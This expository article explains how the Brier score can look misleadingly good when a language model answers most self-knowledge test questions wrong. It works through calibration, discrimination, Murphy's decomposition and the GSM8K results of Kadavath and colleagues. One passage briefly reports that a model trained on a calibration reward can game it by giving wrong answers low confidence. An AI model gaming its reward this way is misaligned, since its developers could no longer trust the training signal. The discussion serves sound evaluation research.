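# The Brier score on questions a model mostly gets wrong: class imbalance in tests of self-knowledge

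## What a self-knowledge test measures and how it is scored

A self-knowledge test measures how well a language model (a system such as GPT or Claude that produces text piece by piece) can tell which of its own answers are right. Testers ask the model questions, mark its answers, and record the probability it gives that each answer is correct, which researchers call its confidence. A person or program relying on the model could use this to accept the confident answers and check the doubtful ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through developers' public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included a measure of how well confidence matched correctness. Research papers do include one, often the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence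 and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

The Brier score can be misleadingly good on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions wrong and gives 0% as its confidence every time. Its error is zero on the 95 wrong answers and one on the five right answers, so its Brier score is 5/100, or 0.05. The scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and a model that gave 50% to everything would score 0.25. But because this model gave every answer the same confidence, nobody could use that confidence to find the five right ones. Its score is low mainly because wrong answers are so common, as the next section explains.

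### How a test runs

For each question, the standard scores need a confidence and a judgement of whether the answer is correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. The judgement is usually easier to obtain. The tester compares a trivia answer with a reference, runs code for a programming task against prepared checks, and may check only the final result of a mathematics problem. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Long free-form answers are hard to score this way because many different texts can be acceptable and a text can be partly right.

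Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran the full sequence on several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first gave the probability that it would answer a question correctly. It then answered, Kale graded the answer against the reference solution, and the model gave a second probability that its answer was correct. The questions came from nine existing datasets of factual recall, logic and mathematics. To keep the measurements stable, Kale selected them so that neither correct nor incorrect answers made up more than 65% of the examples. This selection also rules out the situation in the opening example, which can still arise when a tester uses a hard dataset without selecting questions this way.

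The two probabilities in this sequence concern different events. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence before answering as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, across all the answers it might produce. Confidence after answering concerns only the answer it gave. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on three attempts in ten. Before answering, its confidence should be 30%. Afterwards, it might reasonably give 90% to one attempt and 5% to another, because it can now use the working in each. Kale found that confidence after answering was the better guide in nearly all settings, although the improvement was generally modest.

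Testers must also decide how to get a confidence figure from the model, and the simplest way is to ask for one. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the model gives a figure from 0% to 100%, while in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) it picks one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Testers can ask for stated confidence on almost any task, but the form of the request affects the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

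A tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can use those instead. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of that exact text, which testers usually adjust for length. But the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and the model's probability is divided among them.

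Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, get round this by showing the model its proposed answer and asking whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model then gives to "True". The procedure in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", with and without capitals or a leading space, because a model may treat each spelling as a separate token.

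The remaining method is to train a classifier to predict correctness from the numbers inside the model. Kale uses a linear probe, which takes the model's internal state at the last token of the confidence prompt, computes a weighted sum of its entries and converts the sum into a probability. Kale fits the weights on one set of graded answers and tests them on another. Kadavath and colleagues use a related quantity called P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They usually compute it with an extra output added to the model and trained for this purpose. P(IK) can be computed from the question alone, without the particular answer that P(True) requires.

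### The Brier score

Write pᵢ for the confidence on question i and oᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A test of three questions might go like this:

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | correct (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.6 | incorrect (0) | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.2 | incorrect (0) | 0.04 |

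The squared differences add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Nearly all of the score comes from question 2, where the model leaned towards a wrong answer.

Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for forecasts that give a probability of rain. In a self-knowledge test, a correct answer takes the place of rain, and the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, takes the place of the frequency of rain, which forecasters call the base rate. The model in the opening example is like a forecaster in a desert where it rains on five days in a hundred.

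Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and the same forecasts would score 0.095 on today's 0-to-1 scale. He also noted that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have scored best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time.

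Unlike a rain forecaster, who cannot change the weather, a model produces the answers whose correctness it predicts. This matters when developers use the Brier score as a reward in training. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model trained for calibration alone can give incorrect answers with low confidence, as in the opening example, and still receive a high reward. They therefore keep a separate reward for correct answers.

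What Brier wanted was a score that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge", that is, to report something other than what they believed because it would score better. Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, a term that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. To see that the Brier score has it, let q be the model's true probability of being correct on a question and p the confidence it reports. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected score is

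(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. If q = 0.3, an honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 0.

The linear score fails this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* contrasts it with the Brier score. The linear score averages the absolute differences between forecast and outcome instead of the squared differences. For the same q = 0.3, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. A report of 0 minimizes the expected penalty whenever q is below one half, so a model that is usually wrong would score best by claiming to know nothing.

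The Brier score is *strictly* proper, meaning that no other report does as well as the honest one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss, which counts only whether a report falls on the right side of a threshold, as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. With the threshold at 50%, reports of 60% and 90% receive the same score.

Properness concerns how different reports on the same question are scored, so it does not make low scores on different sets of questions comparable. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise the predictability of the events gets mixed up with the skill of the forecaster. A set of questions that a model nearly always gets wrong is very predictable in this sense.

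### Calibration and discrimination

Useful confidence has two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct at that confidence. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

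Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For discrimination they use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

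Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets the same four right:

| | Confidence on the 4 correct answers | Confidence on the 6 incorrect answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 0.52 | 1 | 0.388 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is no help in choosing between answers. Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is badly calibrated, at 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Model A gets the better Brier score, which depends on both properties. Whether that ranking is appropriate depends on what the confidence is for. A user who had seen enough of Model B's record could learn what 90% and 80% mean and then identify every wrong answer, which no amount of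 experience with Model A would make possible.

Both cases also occur outside made-up tables. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a spam filter like Model B. Its probabilities are unreliable at face value, but its high-confidence messages are much more likely to be spam than its low-confidence ones. Brier saw something similar in a series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities appeared to be related to how often it rained, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

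In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which a model moved in Model A's direction. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, even though the Brier penalty is a strictly proper rule. The model kept to a few favoured confidence values and changed how often it used each, which improved the average match between confidence and accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Their explanation is that the model could learn only from confidence values it tried, and it rarely tried low ones.

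The way testers obtain the confidence can also change which property looks good. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with P(True) on 99 trivia questions per model:

| Model | Confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | stated | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
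| Sonnet | stated | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Sonnet | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |

For DeepSeek, the Brier score is about three times as high with P(True) as with stated confidence, while AUROC is only slightly lower. The average P(True) was 77.6% and the accuracy was 90.9%. The ECE equals this 13.3-point gap, so the calibration error is entirely due to underconfidence. For Sonnet, stated confidence has the lower Brier score but P(True) has the higher AUROC, so which method is better depends on the measure. The AUROC differences call for some caution because DeepSeek got only nine of the 99 questions wrong.

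## How the share of correct answers sets the level of the Brier score

DeepSeek answered 90 of the 99 trivia questions in that comparison correctly. A tester who knew only this total could have given every answer 90.9% confidence and scored 0.083. DeepSeek's stated confidence did better than that, at 0.042, and its P(True) did worse, at 0.132, although both scores are well below the 0.25 that a model gets by giving every answer 50%. What counts as a good Brier score therefore depends on the model's accuracy.

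### The best constant forecast

Suppose a model gives the same confidence c on every question and gets a share a of them right. Its squared error is (1 − c)² on each correct answer and c² on each incorrect one, so

Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²
= (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, except that the observed accuracy replaces the true probability. The term (c − a)² is zero when c = a, so a model that cannot tell which questions it is more likely to get right does best by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence. Its score is then a(1 − a). For Brier's ten rain forecasts, where it rained three times, this value is 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095 on the same scale, a large improvement.

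| Accuracy a | Confidence always equal to a: score a(1 − a) | Confidence always 0%: score a | Confidence always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The Brier score of the best constant forecast improves from 0.25 in the top row to 0.0196 in the bottom row, although the forecast doesn't help anyone find a correct answer in any row. Always giving 0% scores worse than the best constant forecast by exactly a². This difference is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.0004 at 2%, where a model that always gives 0% scores almost as well as one that always gives its exact accuracy.

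Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a commentary for medical researchers, compares the 0.25 benchmark with a(1 − a) and points out that a(1 − a) is never higher. The two are equal only at 50% accuracy. At 5% accuracy, every constant confidence below 50% scores better than 0.25. A model that gave 25% confidence on every question would overstate its accuracy fivefold and still score 0.0875, about a third of 0.25 but nearly twice the 0.0475 given by a(1 − a).

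The same problem arises with very accurate models, since a(1 − a) has the same value at 5% and at 95%. For example, DeepSeek's P(True) has a Brier score of 0.132, which is well below 0.25 but worse than the constant forecast's score.

### Four forecasters on the same 1,000 answers

Suppose now that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them right, the same 5% accuracy as in the opening example. Four forecasters each give a confidence for every one of these answers:

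- "Always 0%" gives 0% to all of them.
- "Always 5%" gives 5% to all of them.
- "Calibrated and informed" picks out 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and gives them 40%. It gives the other 900, of which 10 are correct, a confidence of 10/900, or 1.11%.
- "Overconfident and informed" picks out the same 100 answers but gives them 70%, and gives the other 900 a confidence of 10%.

Both informed forecasters help a user find correct answers. A user who checked only the 100 answers they pick out would find 40 of the 50 correct ones, while one who checked 100 at random would find about five.

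The Brier scores do not reflect this very well. For "overconfident and informed", the squared errors on the 100 picked answers are 0.3² on 40 of them and 0.7² on 60, adding up to 33. On the other 900 answers, the squared errors are 0.9² on 10 and 0.1² on 890, adding up to 17. The total of 50, divided by 1,000, gives a score of 0.05. "Always 0%" also scores 0.05, as in the opening example.

The tie is easier to understand after splitting the score between correct and incorrect answers. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, write it as

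Brier score = a × (mean squared error on correct answers) + (1 − a) × (mean squared error on incorrect answers)

For the four forecasters the two halves come out as follows:

| Forecaster | Contribution of the 50 correct answers | Contribution of the 950 incorrect answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Always 5% | 0.0451 | 0.0024 | 0.0475 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.0242 | 0.0097 | 0.0339 |
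| Overconfident and informed | 0.0117 | 0.0383 | 0.0500 |

The whole penalty for "Always 0%" comes from the correct answers. "Overconfident and informed" has a much smaller penalty on those, but its confidence is too high on the 950 incorrect answers, and the penalty there cancels out the advantage.

When accuracy is 5%, the mean squared confidence on wrong answers gets 95% of the weight in the Brier score. However the model behaves on its correct answers, the score can differ from that mean by at most 0.05, or by at most a when accuracy is a. If the model has substantial confidence in its wrong answers, the score therefore measures little besides that confidence. For example, a model that gives 60% to its wrong answers and 90% to its right ones scores 0.3425. If it gave its right answers 10% instead, it would be more confident when wrong than when right, but its score would rise only to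 0.3825. Lowering the confidence on wrong answers from 60% to 50%, with the right answers still at 90%, would reduce the score to 0.238.

The approximation is poor when confidence on wrong answers is close to zero, because a possible difference of 0.05 is then large compared with the score. "Always 5%" has a mean squared confidence of only 0.0025 on its wrong answers, and about 95% of its score comes from the 50 correct ones. Testers can check whether the approximation holds by computing the two means in Prati and Johari's formula separately. They can also average the two means with equal weights, so that the few correct answers count for as much as the many incorrect ones. A later section covers the drawbacks of this method.

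### Murphy's decomposition

Splitting the score by outcome shows how much of the penalty comes from correct answers and how much from wrong ones, but not whether the cause is poor calibration or a lack of discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition that separates the two.

Sort the answers into groups with the same confidence. Let group k contain nₖ answers with confidence pₖ, and let fₖ be the share of them that are correct. Within one group the confidence is constant, so the formula for a constant forecast applies, and the group's Brier score is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its size, gives

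Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Murphy's version divides the last term again. Because the weighted average of the fₖ is the overall accuracy a, that term equals a(1 − a) minus (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − a)². The result is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²
resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − a)²
uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty. It measures the squared gap between the confidence and the share correct at that confidence, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Resolution rewards sorting the answers into groups with different shares correct. A constant forecast puts all the answers in one group, whose share correct is a, so its resolution is zero. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast and does not depend on the confidence figures. Prati and Johari note that it falls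 from 0.25 for an event that happens half the time to 0.0099 for one that happens 1% of the time.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| Always 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| Overconfident and informed | 0.0161 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |

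The informed forecasters have the same resolution because they sort the answers into the same groups. Their scores differ by the 0.0161 that overconfidence adds, which is slightly more than the 0.0136 that sorting removes. "Always 0%" gains nothing from sorting, but its error in confidence adds only 0.0025 because 0% is only five percentage points below the accuracy.

Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, so at 5% accuracy even perfect separation of right from wrong answers would lower the score by at most 0.0475. "Calibrated and informed", which concentrates four-fifths of the correct answers in a tenth of the questions, achieves a little over a quarter of that reduction. Differences between models that matter a great deal to a user may change the score only in the second decimal place.

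Resolution does not measure whether higher confidence goes with more correct answers. Prati and Johari give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution because the two groups separate the outcomes perfectly. The error appears in the reliability term, which is 1, and the Brier score is also 1.

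If a model never gives the same confidence twice, grouping answers by confidence puts one answer in each group, and fₖ is either 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the model knows. Stated confidence tends to fall on a few round figures, but internal probabilities such as P(True) rarely repeat exactly, so testers usually put similar confidences into one bin. The three parts then add up to the score the model would have had if it had given each bin's average confidence, and Prati and Johari show that the actual score can be higher or lower than this. They also describe a method without bins, which replaces the fₖ with values from the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises. With suitable definitions of reliability and resolution, the parts add up exactly to the original score.

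### Reading the total as calibration

The Brier score depends on more than calibration, although people often describe it as a calibration measure. In the table above, "always 5%" and "calibrated and informed" are both perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.0475 and 0.0339. "Always 0%" and "overconfident and informed" have the same score, although the reliability penalty for "overconfident and informed" is more than six times as large.

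*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a Brier score of 0 as "perfect calibration" and a score of 1 as complete miscalibration. This is correct at the two ends, since a score of 0 requires a reliability term of 0 and a score of 1 requires a reliability term of 1. Scores in between don't measure calibration alone, because a perfectly calibrated model can score anywhere from 0 to 0.25 depending on its accuracy and resolution. The paper notes in the same passage that the score mixes calibration with accuracy.

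Calibration can be a very small part of the Brier score. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, used the two-part version of the decomposition, without Murphy's further division, to study older language-processing programs. In one task, two standard statistical classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression, predicted whether the writer of a tweet had included a smiley. Half the tweets had one. The paper's calibration error is the square root of reliability, and it was 0.105 for naive Bayes and 0.041 for logistic regression. Squared, these give reliability penalties of about 0.011 and 0.002, on a task where uncertainty is 0.25. Naive Bayes had more than twice the calibration error, but the difference would change the Brier score by only about 0.009.

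Hoessly ran simulations in which the true probabilities were known. In one, he spread them evenly between 0 and 1 and added 0.1 to every forecast, capping forecasts at 1, which made the average forecast about 0.095 too high. In another, he added or subtracted 0.1 at random, which left the average forecast correct. The median Brier score was 0.176 both times, so a user could not have told from it whether the forecasts were systematically too high.

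### Comparing scores from different tests

Hoessly lists five mistaken beliefs about the Brier score: that a model is perfect if and only if it scores 0, that the model with the lower score is better, that a low score means good calibration, that a score near a(1 − a) means a useless model, and that reasonable forecasts cannot score above a(1 − a). His examples are medical, but his simulation against the second belief applies directly to models that are usually wrong.

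He fitted two statistical models to data from a United States health survey, one for smoking and one for osteoporosis. About 26.3% of the people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. He then treated the fitted probabilities as the true probabilities, drew simulated outcomes from them, and scored different forecasts over 5,000 repetitions. Perfect forecasts of smoking, which used the true probability for every person, had a median Brier score of 0.168. Osteoporosis forecasts that were 0.1 above the true probability for every person scored 0.064.

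The osteoporosis forecasts gave an average probability of 17% when only 7% of people had the disease, yet they appear far better than the perfect smoking forecasts because osteoporosis is rarer. Constant forecasts of the base rate would score about 0.194 for smoking and 0.065 for osteoporosis. The smoking forecasts clearly improve on their constant forecast, while the osteoporosis forecasts roughly match theirs. Adding 0.1 to a true probability raises the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01, however common the event is, but moving from a 26.3% event to a 7% event lowers the constant forecast's score by nearly 0.13.

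Two scores may not be comparable even if their base rates match. In the journal version of the article, Hoessly (2026) considers three populations in which an event happens half the time overall. Perfect forecasts have an expected score of 0.25 if everyone's true probability is 50%, about 0.167 if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0 if half the people are certain to have the event and half are certain not to. Similarly, at 5% accuracy, the best expected score is 0.0475 if a model has a 5% chance on every question, but 0 if it always solves 50 particular questions and never solves the other 950. A score close to a(1 − a) may therefore mean that little could be known in advance about which questions the model would get right, which is why Hoessly rejects the fourth belief.

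The fifth belief is false because chance can make perfect forecasts score worse than a constant forecast. This happened in about 6% of runs when Hoessly simulated groups of 300 people with true probabilities spread between 0 and 20%.

His objection to the first belief applies only partly to language models. He regards a score of 0 as a likely sign of an error, because a patient's risk is hardly ever exactly 0% or 100%. That reasoning works for confidence given before answering, because a model that solves a problem on three attempts in ten has a 30% chance of getting it right. Once the model has answered, its answer is either right or wrong, so a model that could check its work perfectly would score 0 without any error. A model that got every question wrong and always gave 0% confidence would also score 0.

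Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only on the same data. This is easy for weather or disease, because the outcomes are the same whoever makes the forecast. Two language models that take the same test give different answers and usually have different accuracies, so using the same questions is not enough. Suppose a stronger model answers the 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. It gives 80% confidence to 500 answers, of which 400 are correct, and 20% to the other 500, of which 100 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.09, several times that of "calibrated and informed", but its Brier score is 0.16, more than three times as high as that of "always 0%" on the weaker model's answers. Different ways of getting confidence can be compared directly on one fixed set of answers. This applies to the four forecasters, and to DeepSeek's stated confidence and P(True)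 if both refer to the same answers.

### Do uninformative forecasts win when most answers are wrong?

Some guides to choosing metrics go further and say that the Brier score favours uninformative forecasts when one outcome is rare. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) draws on a large panel of experts to catalogue the weaknesses of metrics used mainly in medical imaging. It says that forecasts for rare events barely change the total, which leads to a "preference of naive systems" when one outcome is much more common than the other. Its companion guide, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), calls the score "prone to favoring naive systems". A naive system here is one that always predicts the common outcome, as "always 0%" does.

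A model cannot expect to do better by giving 0% than by giving its true probabilities. Prati and Johari prove that reporting p when the true probability is q raises the expected Brier score by (p − q)², for every q between 0 and 1. On any set of answers, the true probabilities therefore score better in expectation than "always 0%" by the average of q², which is at least the square of the expected accuracy. If the group shares in the invented test are the true probabilities, the advantage is 0.0500 − 0.0339, or 0.0161. Reinke and colleagues list the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, so "preference" is at best a loose word for what they mean.

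Reporting honest probabilities gives the best Brier score on average, but not on every test. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, reporting 0% every time will score better than reporting the honest 5% whenever the model gets two or fewer right, which happens about 12% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this almost never happens.

The claim has more merit when the competing forecast is not the true probability. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a report of 0% is q² worse than for the honest report, so 0% beats any report more than twice as high as q. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, while a forecast of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. Many people would still prefer the 25% forecast, since 0% rules out something that happens one time in ten. The expected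 Brier score ranks the two forecasts only by their distance from the true probability, which is 10 percentage points for 0% and 15 for 25%. The logarithmic score favors the 25% forecast, because it gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens.

A forecast of more than double the true probability has a worse expected Brier score than a forecast of 0%. When a model is nearly always wrong, slight overconfidence is enough to pass that limit. If an answer has a 1.11% chance of being correct, for example, giving 3% is worse than giving 0%. This explains the tie in the invented test. On the 100 picked answers, "overconfident and informed" gives 70% where 40% are correct. That is less than double, so it gains 0.007 on "always 0%" in the overall score. On the other 900, it gives 10% where 1.11% are correct, which is more than double, and it loses the same 0.007.

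Whether that tie is fair depends on what the confidence is used for. A program that accepts any answer with at least 60% confidence would take all 100 picked answers and be wrong on 60 of them, so the poor score is deserved. But a person with enough past results could correct the figures, as with Model B earlier, and get the same forecasts as "calibrated and informed". In neither case has the rule rewarded dishonesty. Comparing 0.05 with 0.25 does not show that both forecasters know which answers are right.

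*Metrics reloaded* also points out that a naive system is hard to beat on this scale, because the total number of errors has to be smaller than the number of rare events. That condition applies exactly when every confidence is 0% or 100%, because each error then adds one point. Dividing the score by that of a naive system, which the guide suggests for easier reading, doesn't change the condition. An informed forecaster that gave 100% to the 100 picked answers and 0% to the rest would make 60 errors among the picked answers and 10 among the rest. It would score 0.07, worse than "always 0%". If it gave the picked answers 40% instead and kept the rest at 0%, it would score 0.034.

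## The 2022 warning about GSM8K, and how labels create imbalance

Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022, when they tested how well a model could predict its own success on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model failed most of the problems. Its Brier score was better there than on trivia questions, although it was worse at telling which problems it could solve, and the researchers warn about this in a footnote. The imbalance also depended on how they labelled questions as known or unknown, because they counted a problem that the model solves four times in ten as unknown.

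### The experiment

The researchers, who were at Anthropic, trained a classifier to predict P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They had the model answer each training question 30 times, with some randomness so the answers could differ, and graded every answer. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training used the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for this question is 20/30, or 67%. This pushed P(IK) towards the model's success rate on each question.

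One version of the classifier learned only from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The other also learned from arithmetic problems, Python programming tasks and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Neither version saw GSM8K during training, so GSM8K tested whether the classifier could handle a new kind of question. Because the GSM8K problems were so hard, the team used only its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the team graded only the final number.

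| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |

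After the broader training, GSM8K has the lowest AUROC of the five tasks, but its Brier score of 0.121 is better than TriviaQA's 0.145. The footnote calls the GSM8K Brier scores "somewhat misleading" because the model gets most of the questions wrong and P(IK) is low for them. The score of 0.121 is well below the 0.25 that the paper's glossary gives as the chance score, but a forecast that assigns every question the same confidence can also score well below 0.25 when the model gets most questions wrong. If the model knows a fraction a of the questions, the best such forecast scores a(1 − a), which equals 0.121 when a is about 14%. If the model knew fewer than that, this constant forecast could have beaten the classifier.

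Class imbalance can make AUROC and the Brier score disagree, but so can poor calibration. With trivia-only training, arithmetic has a much higher AUROC than Python programming but a worse Brier score. LAMBADA and GSM8K are better evidence of the effect of imbalance, because their AUROCs under trivia-only training are almost the same (0.606 and 0.624) and the classifier was underconfident on both. On LAMBADA, its confidence was uniformly low, far below the model's success rate, and its Brier score was 0.431. Low confidence raises the Brier score much less on a task that the model usually fails, and the GSM8K score was 0.200.

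The footnote's warning matters less for comparisons within the GSM8K row, because both classifiers are tested on the same problems with the same labels. Broader training improved AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 and the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.121, so the classifier got better at this task. It also changed from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### Low scores from small models

The same paper reports a similar effect in its experiments with P(True), where the model judges one of its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues compared four model sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Brier scores did not improve with size on Codex HumanEval, a set of Python tasks graded by running the code. They attribute this to the small models' programs almost always failing, which makes a low Brier score easy to get. On HumanEval, arithmetic and GSM8K, a small model can score very well by giving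 a P(True) close to zero every time. They add that small models are well calibrated on these tasks only because their predictions are trivial.

In the paper, answers with a P(True) above 50% are correct more often than the model's answers in general, and this gap grows with model size. This suggests that larger models are better at judging their own programs, though someone who looked only at the Brier scores might conclude that they are not.

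The best Brier scores came from first showing the model 20 example answers from the same task, each labeled true or false. If nearly every answer to a task is wrong, these examples may mainly teach the model to answer "False". That would fit the paper's finding that adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

GSM8K is no longer a hard test. *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation, reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on it and describes it as effectively saturated. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured average accuracies of 93% to 96% for three open models, the smallest with only 7 billion parameters. Most answers are now correct, so the imbalance on GSM8K has reversed. A constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.062 when that accuracy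 is 93.3%, the same as when it is 6.7%.

### What counts as knowing

In the table above, a question counts as known only if more than half of the sampled answers are correct, which means at least 16 of 30. Suppose a model's true success rate on a question is 0.4, so the question is labeled 0, for unknown. An honest confidence of 0.4 then receives a Brier penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, while a confidence of 0 receives no penalty. If the tester instead scores each confidence against a single sampled answer, which is correct with probability 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.4 and 0.40 for a confidence of 0.

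The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule when the tester uses the over-half label, but the forecaster now has to predict whether most of the answers will be correct. If the success rate is 0.4, at least 16 of 30 answers will be correct about 10% of the time, so the best report is about 10%. The classifier's training pushes it towards 40%. A classifier that learned every success rate perfectly would therefore still lose points on the Brier score. Its AUROC would not fall, because every question with a success rate above one half would still rank above every question with a rate below one half.

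The invented test of 1,000 questions shows how much the choice of label can matter. Suppose the model has a success rate of 40% on each of the 100 picked questions and 1.11% on each of the others, and the tester samples enough answers to measure these rates exactly. The model is right 5% of the time overall, but the over-half rule labels none of the questions as "known", while a threshold of 25% labels 100 of them that way. The first column below gives the scores from earlier, with one answer per question, and the last compares each confidence directly with the success rate.

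| Forecaster | One answer per question | Known if over 50% correct | Known if over 25% correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0161 |
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 | 0.0136 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.0339 | 0.0161 | 0.0361 | 0 |
| Overconfident and informed | 0.0500 | 0.0580 | 0.0180 | 0.0161 |

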